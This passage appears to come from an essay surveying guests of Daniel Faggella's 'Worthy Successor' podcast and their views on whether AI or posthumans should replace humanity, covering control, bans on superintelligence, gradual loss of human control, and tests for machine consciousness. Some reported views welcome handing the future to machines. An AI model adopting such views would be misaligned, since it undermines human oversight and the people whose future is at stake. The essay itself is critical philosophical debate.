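Wilson's title, "Darwinian Forces Shape the Earth Superorganism", extends the idea to the whole planet. A superorganism is a group, such as an ant colony, whose members cooperate so closely that it behaves like one animal. Wilson is best known for arguing that selfish individuals beat generous ones within a group, but generous groups beat selfish groups. Cooperation across the whole Earth is then hard to explain, because Earth has no rival planet. In *This View of Life* (2019), he answers that people must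 manage cultural evolution deliberately, choosing practices for their effects on the whole world. That would give humans a real form of control as stewards of evolution, but the idea comes from his book, not the interview's title. It also leaves open who should manage the evolution of machines.

### Many good futures, or a bridge to one

Anders Sandberg and Richard Ngo seem to want many good futures rather than one, though again the evidence is mainly in the titles of their interviews. Faggella's *Blooming the Space of Intelligence and Value* gives Sandberg's affiliation, the Mimir Center for Long-Term Futures Research, but none of his reasoning. Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, talked about "A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures". A state space is the set of all the conditions a system could be in. Some good regions of it might contain ordinary humans, others merged minds,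 and others both.

If communities can choose different futures, people who want to stay as they are have a better chance of surviving, because they need only one place that will accept them. But a community that grows faster than the rest could take over that place too, a problem Rönn's blissful successor would also face.

Ed Boyden, a neuroscientist at MIT, is known for his work on brain simulation and on optogenetics, a way of switching chosen neurons on and off with light. His episode is titled "Neurobiology as a Bridge to a Worthy Successor", which could mean two things. If software can one day reproduce a particular person's brain, people might live on as copies, which could continue human values in a new form. Alternatively, neurobiology might only show engineers which physical processes produce feelings. That knowledge would let them build a better successor, one that has feelings,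 but it wouldn't preserve anybody.

### Defenders of human control

Dileep George and Andrea Miotti gave interviews in other series, not "Worthy Successor". George's "AGI Destinations" interview, on keeping AI a tool, came out in May 2024. He was then a researcher at Google DeepMind and had earlier co-founded Numenta with Hawkins, who looks forward to machines inheriting human knowledge. A tool can be cleverer than its user, as a chess program is, so George's position requires limits on machines' goals or on what they may decide, but not necessarily on their intelligence.

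Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, spoke about a human-first future in the "AGI Governance" series in December 2024. *A Narrow Path*, which he and his colleagues had published two months earlier, proposes forbidding the development of superintelligence for 20 years while governments build institutions that could control it. The ban would have to stop every company and every country, and Sutton, who thinks humanity never had control, would presumably doubt that anyone could enforce it.

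Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, defended control before a much less friendly audience. Faggella held two "Worthy Successor" symposia in 2025. The speakers at the San Francisco event included Michael Johnson, a later podcast guest, and the writer Ginevra Davis. According to *Wired*, Davis warned that human values might be impossible to translate to AI.

Carson spoke at the New York event, held in September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel reported on it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Carson said he wanted AI "to be a tool that allows human flourishing", and Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree. The audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. Few of them had as much standing in Washington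 as Carson, who was also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. He later appeared in the podcast's series on US-China relations.

Over drinks afterwards, one researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he would accept human extinction, because AIs trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit. This is a very weak form of continuity of values, because learning everything people have written about kindness doesn't guarantee that a system will be kind.

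### Value to whom?

Samuel objects that worth does not exist from a cosmic point of view. It is "always value to someone", and humans are valuable to humans. She does not want to stop the species from changing, though. She thinks Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which urges people to remain "profoundly human", is an insufficient guide because humans have always changed. For example, a farming diet reshaped our jaws. She wants a humanism that helps people decide which changes to accept.

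Faggella could agree that value is always value to someone and still keep his thesis. A successor that can feel is someone too, so its joys have value to it. A worthy successor is also one that people would gladly hand the future to, so it has to be valuable to them. His strongest reply is the question he asked in New York, whether people should tie all their moral aspirations to "23 chromosomes" forever. Any group can say that it is valuable to itself, and slave owners thought they were. If that were enough to decide who should inherit the future, nobody could criticise a group for putting itself first.

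The reply refutes the idea that only humans can matter, but it does not show that anyone should build a successor, because beings who never exist lose nothing, while people alive now could lose everything. People therefore have a strong reason to refuse a succession that would harm them, but much less reason to refuse one they would gladly choose, which is the only kind Faggella's definition covers.

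### Is a merger also a replacement?

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that merging with machines would not avoid this conflict, even though humans would become the successor. Torres thinks that many people in Silicon Valley reject machines built from scratch as successors but still want transformed humans, merged with machines or uploaded into computers, to replace our species. Torres accepts that people can support creating posthumans without wanting them to replace humanity, which is the "coexistence view", but considers this view totally implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted.

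Torres is right that replacement by transformed humans is also replacement. Sutton similarly counts AI-augmented humans as successors. But this doesn't mean coexistence must fail. Humans protect some species they have no use for, and by Bostrom and Shulman's figures, keeping humans in comfort would take 0.01% of a rich future's resources. Humans have also destroyed many species through indifference, so extinction is a real danger, though not a certain one.

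Among Faggella's guests, the objection applies most directly to Boyden, if his bridge is for people. If everyone freely chose to cross it over a century, nobody would have died against their will, but *Homo sapiens* would be gone, and Torres would call that replacement. Boyden could answer that children also disappear when they grow up. That comparison works only if the person who wakes up in software is the one who chose to go, rather than a copy. It also doesn't address what happens to people who refuse or cannot afford to cross.

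A biologist at the New York symposium openly told Samuel that only a select group would make the transition, so his merger would replace everyone left behind, just as Torres describes. Agüera y Arcas's symbiosis and Shear's tissue would escape Torres's objection if people could decline to join and still live decently. Neither image guarantees that, and mitochondria can no longer live outside the cell.

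## Which guests doubt that a successor can be named or judged?

Most guests, whether or not they want a succession, assume that people could tell a good successor from a bad one. Eight others doubt this, or doubt that there is anyone to hand over to. Faggella's descriptions of these interviews include the guests' claims but not his replies. His thesis answers several of these claims, some of them well.

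### Wolfram: intelligence is not a ladder

Stephen Wolfram, who created the mathematical software Mathematica, has the most sweeping objection. Faggella, in *In a Sea of Complexity, Does a "Successor" Exist?*, describes him as arguing that nature may compute in ways just as sophisticated as the human mind, and that goodness, suffering and moral progress may mean nothing beyond the present human context. With the steps filled in from Wolfram's own books, the argument goes roughly like this:

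1. A computation is any process that turns one state into the next by definite rules. Weather does this as much as a laptop does, since physical laws fix how each patch of air affects its neighbours.
2. Very simple rules can produce the most powerful kind of computation.
3. Almost any process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple therefore computes at the same level of sophistication. Wolfram calls this the principle of computational equivalence.
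4. Brains are then no higher than storms, and a superintelligence would be no higher than a brain.
5. Human thought seems special to us because it deals with the things we care about. Goodness is one of those things, so it may have no meaning for minds that care about something else.

A proof supports the second step. It concerns a row of black and white cells, where each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so a table with eight entries gives the whole rule. Matthew Cook, who had worked for Wolfram, proved that one such rule, Rule 110, can carry out any computation that any computer can, given the right starting row and enough time.

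Wolfram uses the word "ruliad" for everything that would result from following all possible computational rules. He told Brian Keating, a physicist with his own podcast, that people are locked in "the prison of what human minds deal with" and can't grasp much else that goes on in the ruliad.

If he is right, a successor could be worthy only by human standards. Apart from those standards, there would be no reason to hand over to it or to refuse, and someone who simply preferred humans would not be making a mistake.

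The third step is the weak one. Cook's proof covers one rule, and nobody has proved anything similar about the weather. Even if the principle is true, it concerns what a system could compute if someone set it up correctly. A thunderstorm won't play chess unless somebody encodes the position in its air and reads the move back out. Given unlimited memory and time, a home computer from the 1980s could compute anything a modern data centre can, but in practice the data centre can do far more. Systems can still be ranked by practical ability, and that ranking is the one that matters for who ends up in control.

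The fifth step doesn't follow from the fourth anyway. Whether a dog with a broken leg suffers doesn't depend on how its brain ranks as a computer, and its pain is already outside the human context.

Faggella ends his description by asking whether intelligence is "a ladder of ascent" or just another pattern, and leaves the question open. He defines a worthy successor as one a person would gladly hand the future to. That definition can hold even if Wolfram is right, because it needs only a human standard. Wolfram's argument is a bigger problem for Faggella's comparison of humans to sea snails, since one morality can be far beyond another only if there is a ladder.

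Wolfram has a second, more practical objection. He and Faggella discussed computational irreducibility in an interview for Faggella's business podcast, released the day after the "Worthy Successor" episode (Faggella, 2026). A process is irreducible if the only way to learn what it will do is to run every step. People might therefore agree about what makes a successor worthy and still be unable to check that a particular one would stay worthy for a million years. Engineers can still prove particular facts about particular programs, for example that one will never open a certain file. David Dalrymple, a later guest, works on guarantees of this kind.

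### Deacon: a "deep fake of intelligence"

Terrence Deacon, an emeritus professor of anthropology and cognitive science at Berkeley, accepts that some systems really want and know things, but doesn't think today's AI is among them. In *AI Is a "Deep Fake of Intelligence"*, Faggella reports Deacon's claim that large language models are statistical models built from human text, which can simulate language without wanting, knowing or caring about what is true. Deacon thinks there is nobody who means the sentences a chatbot produces, just as a deepfake video can show a politician saying things the politician never said.

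His reason comes from a theory of life. The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, explains the theory by contrasting living things with whirlpools. Outside disturbances create a whirlpool, whereas the dynamics of a living thing are internal and directed towards an end. Deacon calls this "teleodynamics".

In his book *Incomplete Nature*, Deacon imagines the simplest system that would have something resembling an interest of its own. A few molecules speed up one another's production, and one by-product assembles itself into a shell around them. The reaction then stops. If the shell cracks, the molecules spill out, start reacting again and build a new one. Deacon thinks even this tiny object has something like an interest because its parts work to keep it in existence, whereas a chatbot loses nothing when it gives a wrong answer.

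Some of this depends on how companies build AI now. "Built from human text" describes only part of the process, since developers also train models by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. That training favours true answers whether or not the model cares about truth, and a proof can be valid even if the machine that produced it wants nothing. "Fake" is therefore a poor word for these systems' abilities, though it may be right about their understanding. Their lack of any need to keep themselves going also depends on design. Engineers could build a machine that had to find its own energy and repair its own parts, or cease to exist.

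Deacon's deeper claim is that only a self-maintaining system can mean or want anything. This claim doesn't depend on what today's machines are like, and it is harder to defend. His shell of molecules shows how something could come to have a stake in its own survival, but it doesn't show that this is the only way wanting can arise.

Faggella can accept nearly everything Deacon says. One of the two traits he requires in a successor is autopoiesis, the self-production of living things, so if Deacon is right, current language models fail Faggella's test. That rules out one candidate but not the idea of a worthy successor. Still, a deepfake can swing an election, and a system that wants nothing could end up running things if people kept handing it decisions. Deacon seems aware of this. In *How to "Fall Up" into a Collective Future with Terrence Deacon*, Delio says Deacon traces the worry from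 Plato's doubts about writing to language models, and asks how handing our capacities to tools can reduce our autonomy as well as produce "astonishing, shared intelligence".

### Schneider and the problem of recognising consciousness

Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, distinguishes life from consciousness, which Deacon's theory closely links. Faggella writes that he and Schneider discussed this distinction and why fluent chatbots can "perform the concept of consciousness" without being conscious. A machine might feel something without being alive, just as a bacterium is alive but probably feels nothing.

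Asking a chatbot whether it feels anything doesn't help us find out whether it does. Suppose a conscious chatbot would claim to be conscious nine times out of ten, because the text it learned from is full of such claims. An unconscious chatbot that had learned from the same text would make the claim just as often, so hearing it shouldn't change your estimate of whether the chatbot is conscious. Denials don't help either, because a company can train a chatbot to deny having feelings whether or not it has them.

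Schneider argues for better tests in her Scientific American article, "If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?" She and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner had earlier proposed one. Researchers would keep an AI away from anything humans have written about consciousness, then ask whether it could make sense of ideas such as surviving the death of its body or swapping bodies. People grasp these ideas easily, presumably because they know from their own experience what it is to have a mind. If an AI grasped them without help, that would be evidence that it has a mind too. Today's chatbots can't take the test fairly because they were trained on human writing about consciousness. A fair version would need a capable system trained on carefully filtered text, but filtering out every novel, diary and prayer would remove much of what makes these systems capable.

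She also proposes replacing small parts of a person's brain with chips to see whether any experience disappears. For example, if the person stopped seeing colours, that kind of chip would probably be the wrong material. But if a chip copied the old part's signals perfectly, the person would report no change even if an experience had disappeared, so the test might miss the loss.

In an interview for the John Templeton Foundation, Schneider told Thomas Burnett that consciousness might need a particular material. She complained that people often judge chatbots by a crude functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. On a podcast from PRISM, an organisation concerned with machine consciousness, she introduced her own theory, "superpsychism", in which consciousness arises from quantum effects at a level beneath space and time. She thinks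 machines could become conscious but is sceptical about current silicon technology, particularly the graphics chips that run most AI.

Her doubts about those chips would no longer apply if engineers changed the hardware, and borrowed talk would be less of a problem in a machine that had learned without human text. Even with both changes, a system's behaviour wouldn't establish whether it has experiences, which is a problem for any test based on behaviour. Her quantum theory is speculative, but the argument about chatbots doesn't depend on it.

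This is the most serious objection to Faggella's thesis, because sentience is the other trait he requires and he has no agreed way of detecting it. It also weakens Rees's condition that the machines be conscious, because he takes capable behaviour as good evidence of consciousness, and that evidence is least reliable when the behaviour is imitation. Wrongly deciding that a machine feels may also be harder to correct than wrongly deciding that it doesn't. People may give the future to something with no inner life and be unable to take it back, whereas if they mistreat a machine that does feel, they commit a serious wrong but can still correct the mistake for later machines.

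### Can anyone fix the aim in advance?

Weaver Weinbaum, an independent researcher who founded the computing network NuNet, thinks intelligence should do more than optimise for existing goals. According to Faggella, Weinbaum wants it to expand the range of possible goals and values, and calls this "open-ended intelligence". For example, a child who learns chess may decide to invent a new game, teach her brother, or write about the history of the bishop, while a chess program only tries to win.

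This is close to Faggella's demand for a mind that keeps developing new kinds of value, so the two may disagree less than they seem to. But it makes a handoff harder to justify, because people would approve a successor for its current values, even though it would be worthy partly because those values would change. A larger space of goals also isn't necessarily better, since inventing a new form of torture enlarges it too. Weinbaum's episode title pairs freedom with "care", which would rule out torture, but care would then be a goal that somebody has fixed in advance.

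Faggella's title, "AI Is Accelerating - But Toward What?", is almost the only evidence of Vincent Müller's position in the interview. In published work with Michael Cannon, Müller, who holds a chair in the ethics of AI at Erlangen-Nürnberg, argues that the usual case for AI as a threat to human existence uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that AI will overtake humans is about general intelligence, which in humans includes asking whether a goal is worth having. The claim that a very intelligent machine could have any goal, however foolish, holds only if "intelligence" means a narrower skill at reaching goals.

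This gives designers of a successor an awkward choice. A machine with only the narrower skill will keep whatever aim they give it but can't judge whether that aim is good, while a machine that can judge its aim may drop it. But being able to reflect doesn't guarantee a good conclusion, since people can think hard about a cruel plan and still carry it out.

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, is less sceptical than the other two. According to a short summary of his *Unfolding New Paradigms of Posthuman Intelligence* (2025), Levin denies that our present bodies are the best possible, finds cognition at every level from molecules to AI, and thinks future beings might be more compassionate than we are. The possibility that new forms of intelligence might put other goals ahead of empathy also came up in the conversation. On his own podcast, Thoughtforms Life, he defines intelligence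 as competence at solving problems in pursuit of a goal, which doesn't require a brain.

Flatworms are a strange example of such competence. Levin's laboratory put them in a barium solution, which destroyed their heads. The worms grew new heads that could tolerate barium, although their ancestors had probably never encountered it. If people overlooked this kind of problem-solving in worms for so long, they might also fail to recognise a mind that deserved the future, or one that threatened it.

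Levin and Deacon disagree about whether life marks a sharp boundary. Levin told Thought Economics, an interview site, that "a continuum, a spectrum, is the null hypothesis", so that anyone who believes in sharp categories has to argue for them. He appeals to evolution and embryonic development, since every person was once a single cell and no one can point to the moment when a mind appeared. That is a good reason to expect borderline cases, but gradual change can still lead to a difference in kind, as when water slowly warms and then boils. A language model did not grow from a cell, so we can't use embryonic development to place it on the spectrum.

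### Is there a separate heir?

Luciano Floridi, who directs Yale's Digital Ethics Center, uses the idea of the "infosphere", the whole environment of information in which people and digital systems now act. Faggella says they discussed what it means for humanity to share this environment with new kinds of agent. Floridi starts from coexistence, like Shear and Agüera y Arcas, who imagine humans and AGI living together, and a shared environment has no single ruling position for a successor to take over.

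Floridi also has an unusual view of what deserves moral concern. In *The Ethics of Information* (2013), he argues that everything that exists has at least minimal worth as information, and that destroying or impoverishing it is wrong. Unlike Peter Singer, he would find some value in machines that filled the galaxy and felt nothing. Faggella lists Singer's interview among the resources for Floridi's episode, perhaps because of this contrast. Faggella himself is much nearer to Singer, since he requires sentience.

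However, sharing an environment doesn't determine who shapes it. Floridi uses the dishwasher as an example. It can't wash dishes the way a person does, so engineers built a box in which a simple machine can do the job. He warns that people may redesign whole cities and workplaces for machines in the same way, until humans are the ones who have to adapt. Control could pass to machines this way without anyone naming a successor.

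In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), Schneider argues that increasingly capable AI systems will connect human users, cloud platforms and everyday devices into one or more "global brain" networks. These networks would process information and evolve goals across the planet, making the shared environment itself an agent. Anyone looking for a conscious successor would then have to decide what to test, because a network isn't conscious merely because the people in it are.

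Benjamin Bratton, a philosopher of technology at UC San Diego, goes furthest in rejecting the idea of a separate successor. Faggella describes him as arguing that intelligence is a planetary-scale process, neither exclusively human nor exclusively biological. In his own writing, Bratton gives the example of climate science. No individual observed the global climate changing. People discovered it through satellites, ocean buoys and computer models as well as their own reasoning, so the knowledge belongs to a system made up of all of them. On this view, no machine could succeed the planet's intelligence, because any machine that people build is already part of it.

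Much of this fits Faggella's image of the torch and the flame. But a process can continue while parts of it disappear. Life on Earth, for example, continued without a break after the asteroid that wiped out most of the dinosaurs. Bratton's description of intelligence could likewise remain true throughout if machines replaced humans, so it is no help in deciding whether to allow that.
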